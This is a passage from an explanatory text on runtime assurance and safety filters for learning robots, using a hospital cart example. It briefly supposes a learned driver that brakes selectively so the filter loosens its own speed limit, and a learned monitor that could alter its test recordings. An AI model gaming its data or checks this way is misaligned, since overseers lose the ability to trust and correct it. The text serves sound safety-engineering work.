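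The theorem also requires that some available command always satisfies the condition. At the edge of the safe set, the cart must brake at v/τ, which is at most 1.0 m/s² and just within its ability. With hot tea on board, it may brake at no more than 0.6 m/s², so the designers would have to lengthen the gap to 1.67 s. The cart would then slow down earlier and more gently than under Simplex.

Such filters already run outside the laboratory. In *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested one on a four-legged robot underground. The filter turns every point of a laser scan into a barrier and merges the barriers into one, so that the onboard computer can run it fast enough. The robot operated reliably despite moving obstacles, unsafe commands and sudden jumps in its estimated position.

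### Does the learner really stay outside the safety argument?

According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers do not have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes, and verification does not get harder as that controller grows more complex. For a controller that changes every day, this is the main attraction of the whole approach. (They add that a filter does not replace having some confidence in the controller.)

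*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when the safety guarantee holds for a physical controller that can estimate its state only through imperfect sensors. The paper begins by explaining that testing each proposed action separately, a common practice, breaks the guarantee.

Suppose the cart's planner looks for a way around a bed when every route is unsafe. A statistical test wrongly admits an unsafe route 5% of the time. The planner submits routes one after another and takes the first that passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe route passes is

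1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

after k proposals. That is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. The planner needs no bad intent for this, because learned planners normally retry after a rejection. If the errors all occur together, retrying adds no risk, but the designers usually cannot count on that.

Designers can fix this problem by certifying the whole set of admissible actions at once. The filter computes the set before it considers any proposal, and the designers limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. Suppose the person is between 1.1 and 1.3 m away and the floor allows a deceleration between 0.8 and 1.0 m/s². The cart could stop in all of these cases from any speed up to about 0.98 m/s, and this set of speeds stays the same however many proposals the planner submits.

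Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe proposals that holds for every possible planner. Over T decisions, it gives the bound

P(violation) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + η

where rₜ is the risk that the set at step t contains an unsafe action. The last term, η, is the design-time residual: the risk that the analysis of the fallback and of the machine's behaviour is itself wrong. The bound stays the same if someone replaces the planner in the middle of a journey, even with a malicious one. A worse planner only makes the cart stop more often.

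However, the sum grows quickly. At ten decisions a second, the cart makes 36,000 an hour. Keeping the risk of a collision below 0.001 an hour requires an average risk per decision below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, even if η is zero. With a risk of 5% per decision, the bound reaches 100% after two seconds and is useless.

Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics in only one place. The software keeps a range of possible states that contains the true state throughout the journey, except with a small probability Γ. A fixed calculation then allows only actions that are safe for every state in the range. The bound becomes Γ + η, however many decisions the cart makes. The range has to contain the true values of all quantities at once, and separate intervals do not ensure this, since thirteen independent 95% intervals are all correct only 51% of the time.

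The proof also requires every action to pass through the filter. Agarwal's robot arm would fail this condition because it carried out the unfiltered command when no command satisfied the constraints. A filter that skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence would also fail. Wan and colleagues cover only a single filter and do not say how engineers should compute the safe actions, which is often the hardest part.

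### When two floors look the same

A filter can be both reliable and useful only if its sensors can distinguish the situations that matter. Suppose 1.0 m/s is safe on a dry floor but not on one with a clear film of polish. Let r be the probability that the filter admits this speed on the polished floor, and β the probability that it refuses it on the dry one. Let δ measure how well the available readings separate the two floors, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

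r + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and the designers accept a 1% risk on the polished floor, then β is at least 0.89. With the same readings, any filter would let the cart drive at full speed on at most 11% of the occasions when it would be safe.

The designers could rule out the polish at design time by having the hospital agree not to use it. Alternatively, the cart could keep to a speed that is safe on both floors. If no action is safe on both, it must use its fallback. The cart could also improve its readings, for example by braking briefly at the start of each corridor, because it decelerates differently on the two floors.

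### Robots that learned behind a filter

Cai and colleagues built a forest robot that uses this division. The robot learned up to 20 times a second, while its non-learning safety component ran at 200 cycles a second. The safety component took over when the robot came within 1.2 m of an obstacle or its body height differed from the normal 30 cm by more than 15 cm. In one test, the robot learned to move directly from camera data over 20 consecutive trips. It completed 19 without falling or colliding, and on the other it entered terrain it could not handle.

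Three rival systems also had backups, but they lost balance on 6 or 7 of 20 trips and collided on 2 to 4, so a backup alone was not enough. One difference is that Cai and colleagues' learner stores the safety component's actions and mixes them into its own as it nears the edge of the safe set. The results are encouraging but limited, because by the 3/n rule even 20 independent trips without an accident only bound the accident probability at about 15%.

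Interventions can also make a learned controller worse at its job. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A robot arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. Without a filter it hit the obstacle in every run, and with a filter it never did. But the filter pushed the arm into positions that were missing from the training data, and one model then rarely finished. These are the shares of its 20 runs per task that reached the goal, whether or not the arm hit something:

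| Training and filter | Sponge | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 30% | 45% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, with filter | 5% | 5% |
| Demonstrations along varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% |
| Demonstrations of going around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 90% |

For the other model, the filter alone raised success from 35% to 40% on the sponge task but cut it from 70% to 40% on the drawer task. Varied training again helped on both tasks, but it did not replace the filter. Without a filter, the first model's better-trained versions still hit familiar obstacles in 20% to 35% of sponge runs and unfamiliar ones in 50% to 65%.

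The cart's learned driver could have the same problem if the filter steers the cart to a side of the corridor where it has never driven. The cart wouldn't hit anyone, but it might stay there and block a bed. The designers should therefore train the driver on situations that the filter is likely to create.

A filter also protects only against what its specification covers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) reports a driving simulation with faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up the remaining fuel. A Simplex filter for driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the vehicle completed 44% of its missions, the same as without a filter. A monitor that also checked the mission raised the completion rate to 73%. Similarly, a perfect collision filter would still let the cart drive into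 an isolation ward.

### When the filter itself learns

The guarantees above assume that the filter's model of the machine is right. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha's *RSimplex* points out that physical failures can change a machine's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. A slippery floor has the same effect. If the deceleration drops to 0.5 m/s², the cart needs 1.04 m to stop from 0.8 m/s, but its filter still assumes 0.72 m, so the cart will hit the door.

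Letting the filter use the deceleration that the cart has learned would make the assured part depend on learning. Wan and colleagues' result lets engineers replace the planner freely only if they leave the estimate of the possible states, the admission calculation and the fallback unchanged. If the filter takes its limits from a learned hazard model, the admission calculation changes every time the model does.

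Treating the deceleration as one more unknown part of the state is one way to preserve the result. The estimate may then change, as long as the estimation method stays fixed and its range contains the true value. But the range must be valid for every possible driver, and the driver influences the data. Suppose the cart rewards its learned driver for speed, and the driver comes to brake mostly on dry patches. The log would show strong braking, and the filter would raise the limit for the whole ward, so the driver would have loosened its own restriction without bypassing the filter.

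Some filters that adapt during operation offer a weaker guarantee. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts its switching threshold in response to its own errors. An error means that the estimated safety margin turned negative, though the machine may still recover. The method limits the average error rate over a long run, not the risk of each decision. At an average of 1%, the cart could make 360 errors in an hour, including several in a row in front of the same patient. Latent safety filters are a harder case because their safety boundary is learned, and Agrawal and colleagues also let the user change the constraint during operation.

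*LBA-CBF* (2026) keeps more of the guarantee by choosing among models that engineers supply beforehand. For the cart, these might describe floors on which it decelerates at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 m/s². The filter compares each model with recent measurements, drops those that fit badly and enforces the constraints of all the rest. If it drops none, it is as cautious as a filter designed for every floor on the list. The guarantee holds only if at least one remaining model is cautious enough for the real floor. If the real deceleration is 0.3 m/s², none of the three is. The method also does not specify how readily the filter should drop models during operation.

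### Outer limits, tightening and approval

Designers can restrict a learning filter by setting a fixed outer limit, by letting it only tighten, or by requiring outside approval before it relaxes. Suppose they have verified a cart's speed of 0.78 m/s for the slipperiest floor they expected, where the cart decelerates at 0.5 m/s². A new polish reduces the deceleration to 0.4 m/s², and the cart correctly learns to slow to 0.72 m/s. Later, faulty data suggest a deceleration of 1.0 m/s², although the polish is still there.

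| Rule for the filter | Speed after the faulty data | Stopping distance on the polish | Speed once the floor really allows 1.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction on learning | 1.00 m/s | 1.75 m | 1.00 m/s |
| Fixed outer limit of 0.78 m/s | 0.78 m/s | 1.15 m | 0.78 m/s |
| Learning may only tighten | 0.72 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.72 m/s |
| Relaxing needs outside approval | 0.72 m/s unless someone approves more | 1.00 m at 0.72 m/s | Up to 1.00 m/s after approval |

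A fixed outer limit gives a full guarantee only for the conditions it was designed for, and the polish here is worse than those conditions. The limit also has to be safe without any help from learning. A limit of 1.0 m/s would be useless on a wet floor, since the faulty data already lead to that speed. Within a sound limit, learning can still improve the machine's behavior. The filter in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) chooses commands using a learned estimate of the cost of later interventions, but it enforces the barrier condition exactly, so a bad estimate can make the machine clumsy without weakening the guarantee.

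Allowing learning only to tighten limits fits Wan and colleagues' theorem best. If the filter admits only actions in both the certified set and the learned one, learning can remove actions but never add any. Evidence also justifies lowering a speed limit much sooner than raising it. But the cart never recovers from a mistaken reduction, and after a few years of isolated bad readings it might barely move. The cart can also be going faster than the new limit when a sudden reduction takes effect. Like CORE, *LBA-CBF* has to assume that a change does not by itself put the machine outside its safe set. The cart's designers would need a verified way to slow it from the old limit to the new one.

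Outside approval lets the cart recover, but it takes time and depends on the person who approves. A technician who looks only at the faulty log will make the same mistake as the cart, so they should measure the braking distance themselves. The F-16 system makes the choice easier by offering pilots two prepared settings, a normal one and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying. The hospital could similarly choose between 0.78 and 0.93 m/s for each ward, after the designers have tested both.

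The rules work better together. Under the earlier update rule, which tightens quickly and relaxes slowly, the cart could return to the outer limit by itself after enough good stops, provided they were spread over the whole floor so that the learned driver could not select them. Going faster than the outer limit would need approval. On a floor worse than the designers expected, faulty data could still let the cart drive too fast, but only up to 0.78 m/s.

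*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, recommends that engineers identify which safety checks to repeat after each update, and that they test the updated controller together with its monitor, filter and fallback. If the hospital wants to raise the limit to 0.93 m/s, approval should therefore require braking tests with the current learned driver, which has never driven that fast.

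## Verifying a hazard model that changes

Suppose the cart passes its braking tests at 0.93 m/s on Monday and revises its braking estimate on Tuesday. It then drives with an estimate that nobody has tested. Engineers can verify only one version of the hazard model, try to verify every model that the update rule could produce, or check each new model before the cart uses it.

### Three targets for verification

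Let â be the deceleration stored in the hazard model and a the real deceleration on the floor. The cart drives at the speed v for which

0.5·v + v²/(2â) = 1.0

so a stored value of 0.8 m/s² gives 0.93 m/s. To verify a snapshot, engineers prove that a cart with this one value stops within 1.0 m wherever a is at least 0.8 m/s². The proof takes a line of algebra and a day of braking tests can support it, but it lapses when the stored value changes. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, therefore consider certification of a pre-deployment snapshot a poor match for systems whose models and surroundings keep changing.

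To verify the update rule, engineers prove the property for every â that the rule could store:

0.5·v + v²/(2a) ≤ 1.0 whenever a ≥ â

The left side equals 1.0 when a = â and shrinks as a grows, so the proof covers infinitely many models. Its weakness is that it assumes the floor is at least as good as the stored value, which no proof about the software can establish. Engineers could drop this assumption by requiring the cart to stop in time with any permitted value on any expected floor. But if some floors allow only 0.5 m/s², the cart must then never exceed 0.78 m/s, the fixed outer limit from the previous section.

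Richer models make such proofs much harder. A rule that retrains a neural network can produce a vast set of networks with no simple description, and one that adds hazards can produce entries that nobody imagined when writing the proof.

The cart needs a verifier, on board or on a nearby computer, to check each new model before use, and it keeps using the old model until the check is complete. This delay is harmless if the new model would raise the speed limit, but dangerous if the new model would lower it. A lower limit should therefore take effect immediately, through a slowdown that the designers have already verified.

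Another weakness of this option is that a false model can pass, because the verifier compares the model only with the specification. The faulty data in the earlier polish example would produce such a model. It would give a stopping distance of 1.0 m, correctly calculated from that data, when the real distance is 1.75 m. The check therefore needs evidence that the learning software did not use, such as a separate sensor's measurements of a few stops.

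### Why verification goes out of date

Each of these proofs needs a stated property, and nobody has written one for an unlisted hazard. Zheng and colleagues call this the specification bottleneck. Requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unstated expectations. Suppose the cart finds that hard stops spill tea, and a language model drafts the rule "brake at no more than 0.6 m/s²". A verifier can prove that the cart obeys the rule, but not that the rule is enough to prevent spills, since a bump at the lift door may also spill tea. Zheng and colleagues want language models to propose such rules, independent tools to check them, and people to review the result. This process should catch contradictory rules more reliably than missing ones.

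Evidence also becomes outdated as the system changes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, calls anything that undermines one a "defeater". In one of its examples, engineers evaluated a test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether a test result is correct, against an earlier version of the system. Even if that evaluation was excellent, it no longer fully supports the claim.

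How much of the earlier evidence still holds depends on what changed. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each component a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. If a new version meets the same contract, engineers need to re-examine only that component. For example, the cart's braking estimator might guarantee that the stored deceleration is never higher than the real one. If a new estimator still meets this guarantee, the stopping proof remains valid. But if the new estimates let the cart drive at 0.93 m/s, its clean record at 0.78 m/s does not show that the higher speed is safe, because patients may react differently to a faster cart.

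When a software change makes earlier safety evidence out of date, a manufacturer may be tempted to discard only the unfavourable evidence. Participants in the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues summarise discussed statistics based on miles without a crash, which assume that every vehicle ran the same software. After a crash, a manufacturer may argue that the crash should not count because the next software build has fixed its cause. But a change large enough to justify excluding the crash also casts doubt on the crash-free miles driven before the change.

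A neural network uses the same weights for every floor, so training on one floor can erase what it learned about another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network correctly predicts a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² on wet vinyl, trains for a month on dry corridors, and then predicts 0.7 m/s² for the vinyl. On the next wet day the cart drives there at 0.88 m/s and needs 1.22 m to stop. Tests on recent data would miss the error because they contain only dry floors. The cart should therefore keep a set of past stops from every floor and test each new version of the network against all of them. A table with a separate number for each floor avoids the problem, but it cannot use stops on one floor to improve the estimate for a similar one.

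When carts learn individually, copies of one product also come to behave differently, so their records can no longer be pooled. Showing from one cart's record that its incident probability is below one in a million takes the 82 years calculated earlier. Pooled records from a thousand identical carts could show it in 30 days. For aviation, pooling isn't enough even when all copies are identical. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that testing for a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take around 115,000 years with one copy and still more than 100 years with 1,000.

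Carts with different models still share an update rule, so engineers can pool evidence about the rule, such as how often a stored deceleration exceeded the real one. Evidence about collisions is harder to pool because collisions depend on the driving speed each cart has learned.

The same doubts apply to a monitor that learns. An anomaly detector on the cart might learn what a normal stop looks like. If a slippery polish stays on the floor for weeks, the detector may learn to treat long stops as normal and no longer raise an alarm. The seminar participants saw AI-based monitors as a distant research goal, because such monitors would make it even harder to argue that the system is safe. A fixed test can catch the worst errors. For example, the cart could replay recordings of ten known overruns to the detector every night and switch the detector off if it misses one. The learning software must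 not be able to change the recordings, or the test could change along with the detector and no longer catch its errors.

### Checking only the next few seconds

A learned safety filter is hard to verify because its safe set may be represented by a neural network, called a neural certificate. If the network satisfies the conditions for a control barrier function in every state, the machine is safe. But with six variables, checking every state would take the trillion-point grid mentioned earlier, whereas checking a single path through the same space takes only about 100 points.

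Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use this difference. Their monitor checks the certificate only where the machine could go next:

- It calculates all states that the machine could reach within a short time. For this it needs a model of the machine's motion and the limits of its commands, but no access to the controller.
- If none of these states is unsafe, it waits for the next observation.
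- If some are unsafe, it finds the certificate's boundary between the current state and the unsafe ones, and checks whether the certificate's conditions hold there. The type of network they use is linear within small regions, so each check involves only linear inequalities.
- If a condition fails, it raises a warning, and the machine can switch to its fallback before it leaves the region where the certificate holds.

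They prove that a positive result is reliable if the timing is right. Let ε be the time between observations and h the time that the machine needs to reach safety. Each check must look ahead by

2ε + h

and must finish in less than ε. The two extra intervals cover the time while the check runs and the time until the next result is ready. From 1.0 m/s the cart needs 1.5 s for a full stop, so with an observation every 0.1 s it would have to look 1.7 s ahead and finish each check within 0.1 s.

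The case study is a simulated satellite that approaches another one and has to stay within a safe region along its line of sight. Three variables describe its relative position and three its relative velocity, and it receives a new command every 0.1 s. The team compared a full check of four certificates before operation with monitoring in 323 runs from random starting points:

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Full check before operation | Runs with a warning, looking 4 s ahead | Runs with a warning, looking 20 s ahead |
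|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Correct, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | Correct, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | No result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | Faulty, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

Monitoring took less than 16 ms per step on average, even when looking 20 s ahead, well within the 0.1 s control interval. It also found faults in the certificate that the full check could not resolve in two hours.

The average check time does not quite establish the guarantee, because the theorem requires every check to finish in time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary, where the monitor has more regions to examine, and that a fallback may then start too late. The lookahead also has to be chosen carefully, because at 20 s the monitor raised a warning in about half the runs with each of the two larger networks. A warning does not necessarily mean that the satellite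 would have left the safe region, since the monitor accounts for every state the satellite might reach.

The method suits a changing model because each check is independent of earlier ones. If the cart revised its certificate overnight, the new certificate would not need a two-hour proof before the morning round. This is an extrapolation, since the study used fixed certificates. The method also still requires a correct model of the cart's motion. If the monitor is set for a deceleration of 0.8 m/s² on a floor that allows only 0.5 m/s², the cart can reach states that the monitor did not check.

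### Dividing the proof between release and operation

Engineers can reduce the verification work during operation by proving beforehand whatever does not depend on the unknown values. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method built on this principle. ENTRUST is for systems with a control loop that monitors conditions, analyses them, plans a new configuration and carries it out.

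Before release, engineers build two kinds of model. The models of the control loop are complete. A model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of states, verifies that the loop never gets stuck and can always reach its fallback. Engineers leave gaps in the models of the machine and its surroundings for values that nobody can know yet.

In operation, the loop fills in these gaps from measurements. A second, probabilistic model checker then verifies whether the current configuration still meets the requirements. If it does not, the loop searches for one that does, or else selects the fallback.

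One example is an underwater vehicle with several sensors, whose measurement rates can change during a mission. The vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 m travelled, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. The software can satisfy these requirements by changing the speed or switching sensors on and off, and it verifies them again after each change. If it finds no suitable configuration within 2 s, the vehicle must stop. Engineers can verify the stopping requirement before release because it does not depend on the sensor rates. ENTRUST uses the same division for a currency trading system, which skips an order if the software finds no acceptable combination of services within 2 s.

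The safety argument has the same two parts. At release, it contains the evidence about the control loop and placeholders for the rest. The software fills in the placeholders after its first pass through the loop and replaces their contents after every reconfiguration. It also stores the old versions so an investigator can later see why it accepted a setting.

On the cart, engineers would prove before release that the update loop always responds and can always trigger the plain stop. In operation, the loop would insert the measured deceleration and verify a speed for it. But the 2 s limit would be far too long, because at 1.0 m/s the cart covers 2 m in that time. The cart would have to slow down before the loop verified a speed.

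ENTRUST combines two of the verification targets, since engineers verify the procedure once and the software verifies each new model. It can be wrong in the way described above, because a proof can be valid even when the model contains a false measurement. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements are correct and leave checking their completeness to other methods. For example, if the requirements omit hot tea, the software can complete its safety argument without considering it.

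### Keeping the safety case current

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, which engineers would keep revising throughout a system's life. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a general framework. Engineers using it would identify sources of uncertainty, analyse data from operation, and update both their confidence in the safety case's claims and the reasoning behind them. In 2024 Denney and Pai developed a numerical version, which uses counts from operation to update estimated probabilities and, through them, the overall risk.

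Troubitsyna and colleagues report a clear split between researchers who treat the argument in a safety case as a model that software can compute on and others who see it mainly as a way for people to communicate about risk. The second group would do the calculations separately and cite the results as evidence. The disagreement matters in practice because a program that changes a number inside the argument may leave in place a paragraph of reasoning that no longer makes sense.

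Both approaches need measurements that can show a claim is false. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls these safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, and engineers attach it to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as stated. Lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, record past harm, while leading indicators, such as the number of uncertain classifications by a camera, can warn of harm before it happens.

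An SPI for the claim that the cart's braking estimate is cautious enough could be the share of stops in which the real deceleration was lower than the stored one, with a threshold of 1%. The cart can measure this itself. The indicators need supervision too, because a broken sensor reports no violations. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues mention a proposal by Daniel Ratiu and colleagues for "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the SPIs still work and challenge the safety case if they don't.

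### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An SPI with only two possible results discards information, since ten clean stops and ten thousand look the same. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use subjective logic to keep track of how much evidence there is. It represents an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r favourable observations and s violations, they are

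b = r/(r + s + 2)

d = s/(r + s + 2)

u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight for having no prior information. Before any observations, the uncertainty u is 1. After 98 favourable ones, the opinion is 0.98 belief, no disbelief and 0.02 uncertainty. Two violations then change these values to about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. This is ordinary Bayesian counting in a different form. Adding half of the uncertainty to the belief gives the same estimate that Hartsell and colleagues used for their barriers.

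Herd, Heinemann and colleagues consider counting too slow to react to danger, so their rule adds a penalty. The software collects observations in windows, for example of ten, and computes an opinion about each window. It first adds the window's evidence to the earlier evidence. Then it shifts part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the window contained a violation. The shift doesn't change uncertainty, because a violation is evidence against the claim, not a lack of evidence. The operator for this shift comes from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (2025).

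The penalty makes a large difference. Suppose the share of belief that moves is equal to the belief in a violation. After 98 favourable observations, a window with two violations would then have these effects:

| Size of the window | Belief by counting alone | Belief with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 observations, both violations | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 10 observations | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 100 observations | 0.98 | 0.96 |

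With a window of ten, the opinion becomes 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The record looks as if it contained about 20 violations instead of two, and the cart would need about 430 clean observations to bring belief back to 0.96. This matches the earlier advice to tighten quickly and relax slowly. However, the result depends heavily on a window size that somebody has to choose, and it no longer estimates how often violations occur. The cart could use it to trigger a slowdown, but should not use it in its bow-tie calculation.

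Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested their rule in a driving simulation with a camera system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before operation, the system had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of 0.956. In the simulation, a frame counted as a violation if the system missed at least half of the nearby cones. Belief dropped when cones partly hid one another, then recovered slowly. Uncertainty fell as observations accumulated.

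The belief of 0.956 reflects how often the detector finds a cone, not how sure anyone can be that the detector is good enough. With this much data, it is almost certain that the detector finds at least 90% of cones under the test conditions, and almost certain that it does not find 99%. A safety case therefore needs to include the required detection rate as well as the observed one.

The simulation also supplied the true positions of all cones, which a car on a real road would not have. The rule suits the cart's braking estimate better because the cart can measure every stop.

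### Separate guarantees for separate situations

CUBICS, the method that Herd and colleagues tested on driving images, keeps a separate opinion for each situation, such as rain at night. In a synthetic test with eight situations and 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates converged on the failure rates the team had built in, and the margins stayed wider for the rarer situations.

The method also combines these opinions into an overall opinion, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In the tests on driving images, this gave the same overall detection rate for people as pooling all the data. But the stated uncertainty was 21 times as large, because it included doubt about the rare situations and about how often they occur.

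For the safety case, the separate opinions are more useful than the overall one. Engineers have to improve the detector or exclude those conditions if a detection rate is low and certain, but they need more tests if it is uncertain. The data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Ordinary counting would give a detection rate of 0%, while CUBICS gave an estimate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which means more data is needed.

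Separate records also protect against forgetting, since new evidence changes only the records for situations in which it may have arisen. But they depend on correct labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned clear-day results to fog at dawn, even small amounts of misplaced data noticeably raised the estimate for fog. The number of situations also grows quickly. Four kinds of floor, three loads, two levels of light and three levels of crowding would give the cart 72 situations, so 1,000 stops would provide only about 14 for each. Even if all 14 were good, the uncertainty would be 0.125.

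### Reopening a claim

Once an opinion has changed, someone has to work out which parts of the safety case it affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes machine-readable labels on the claims for this purpose. One label might set a minimum confidence of 0.95, below which the claim reopens and its evidence needs review. Another gives the estimated cost of producing the evidence again. After a software update, engineers would classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, then renew the evidence where necessary, considering cost and importance for safety.

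The case study is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility. It slows down when radiation exceeds one threshold and halts when it exceeds a higher one, and in both modes it ignores commands from its operator. One model checker verified that the component enforcing these modes can never get stuck. A second model checker calculated probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties, a plug-in reruns the probabilistic checks and rebuilds that part of the safety argument.

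This reduces the risk that the argument and the specification no longer match. But the team has implemented only the design-time part and inserts the labels by hand. It still plans to add the monitors that would reopen a claim during operation and the analysis after an update. The robot's safety argument can therefore be kept up to date with changes in its specification, but not yet with changes in the storage facility.

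### The claim that nobody wrote

Sceptics object that all these methods only update confidence in claims already in the safety case. Suppose the cart has made 100,000 stops, all within 1.0 m, but some of them spilled hot liquid and scalded patients. Every stop, including those, counts as evidence for the stopping claim, so belief in that claim is 0.99998. No number of further stops would reveal that the safety case lacks a claim about spills.

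Several supporters of these methods accept this limitation. Herd and colleagues write that their overall guarantee does not cover situations that nobody has encountered or conceived. The seminar participants considered unknown unknowns unavoidable in practice and warned that ignorance can produce unjustified confidence. A precise number can add to that confidence, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate quantitative confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. Zheng and colleagues advise against combining proofs, statistics and field observations into a single score, because each provides a different kind of support.

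One reply is that engineers should search for missing claims as a separate task. *Assurance 2.0* compares defeaters with hazards and says engineers should search for defeaters when they evaluate a system's safety case as systematically as they search for hazards when they design the system. In particular, they should ask whether the evidence would also support a counterclaim. A record of short stops supports the claim that the cart protects people from collisions, but it is equally compatible with the claim that the cart injures them with hot liquid.

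*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that a safety case is incomplete until each potential defeater has been either dismissed or accepted as a remaining doubt. It also recommends a procedure for investigating new doubts that arise after release, starting with the most important. *Defeater Cards* proposes recording the reasons for each decision, especially each dismissal, so that a reviewer can check them later. On the ward, someone would then have to answer a nurse's remark about a wet tray even if every SPI was satisfied.

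This procedure is sensible, but it depends on someone first having the doubt. The original hazard analysis had the same limitation, although the people looking for gaps now have experience from operation.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that testing never has to provide all the confidence. Aircraft certification succeeds because engineers already have good reasons to believe that a system contains few or no critical faults, and testing adds to that belief. Some seminar participants similarly suggested using a strong safety case as the starting point for Bayesian updates during operation. This answers the complaint that operational data are too scarce, but not the one about the missing claim, because an incomplete analysis would make the initial confidence too high.

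The most useful response is to count harm whatever its cause. The seminar participants described "black box" monitoring, which records unwanted events for the whole system, alongside indicators for individual claims. The hospital could record every injury near the cart. If a patient is scalded while all the cart's indicators are satisfied, the safety case must be missing something, even if nobody yet knows what. A scale under the tray could reveal spills before anyone is hurt.

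Counting injuries also bounds the total risk, including the risk from unlisted hazards. If the cart has 100 encounters a day and injures nobody for a year, the 3/n rule puts the probability of an injury from any cause below about one in 12,000 per encounter. The bound holds only if staff report every injury, the encounters are independent and the cart behaves the same way all year. A cart that keeps changing its own hazard model may not meet the last condition.

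## Learning through the developer's fleet updates

A cart's safety record is hard to interpret if the cart keeps changing its own hazard model. Fleet learning, in which people at the developer decide what the carts learn, avoids this but takes longer. A cart that has scalded someone will keep braking the same way until the developer's engineers understand the problem and send a correction.

### From an event to an update

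The process starts with detection. The hospital cart cannot upload everything its camera records, so it might save only the data around triggers the designers chose in advance, such as a stop harder than 0.6 m/s² or an intervention by the safety filter. If a spill sets off none of these triggers, the developer learns of it only when someone complains.

In the next step, triage, people decide whether a report describes a one-off event, a known hazard that has become more frequent, or a new hazard. The robotaxi company Waymo divides this work between its Field Safety Committee, which reviews events and can restrict where the cars drive, and its Safety Board, which decides on recalls. Both appear in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A recall of this kind is a formal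 notice of a safety defect, and the remedy can be a software update.

Engineers then revise the hazard analysis. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes collecting the software changes, monitor logs, incident reports and reopened safety claims in one package and deciding for each affected claim whether it needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review.

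The revised analysis should also cover the people who run the system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt STPA to the development and operation of AI systems, and they count a person or an organisation as a possible controller. On this view the developer controls the fleet by sending updates, and the fleet's reports are its feedback. An update can then be unsafe in the same ways as a braking command: wrong, missing or too late. (Their case studies are two medical systems and a family of image generators, so they have not tested the method on vehicles.)

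After engineers change the code or retrain a model, they run regression tests, which repeat old test cases to check that the new version still handles them. In a staged release, the developer then updates a few machines and watches their safety performance indicators before updating the rest, and the cycle begins again.

A staged release catches only fairly common errors. Suppose a new version of the cart's software causes one extra spill per 1,000 cart-days. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 3,000 cart-days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That takes 30 days with 100 carts and 300 days with ten.

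Waymo's recall filings from 2025 and 2026 describe only changes that people at the company approved and sent to the fleet. They contain no information on whether any safety-relevant model also learns on the vehicle between updates.

### How an update led cars to pass school buses

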